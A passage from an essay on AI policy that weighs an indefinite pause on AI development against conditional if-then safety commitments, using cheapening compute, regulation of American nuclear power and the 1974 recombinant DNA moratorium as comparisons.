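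A very long pause would delay medical advances and economic growth, and governments would have to enforce it against countries that could become extremely rich by breaking it. Enforcement would get harder as computing became cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if restrictions made chips ten times as expensive, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in about 7 to 10 years. Restrictions on chip production would slow that progress, but governments might need intrusive surveillance to stop people from developing better algorithms.

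These are strong objections to an indefinite global ban, but they do not clearly favour if-then commitments. A rule that requires adequate safeguards can also stop development indefinitely if nobody knows how to build them, as METR acknowledged in 2023. Regulators can turn a conditional rule into something close to a ban by raising their requirements. American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, although building a reactor has remained legal. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it might be less likely to become permanent than a safety standard with no expiry date.

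Some moratoriums have ended quickly. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The pause ended the following year, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under conditional rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack, including a small field, little commercial competition and laboratory methods for containing the organisms they feared.
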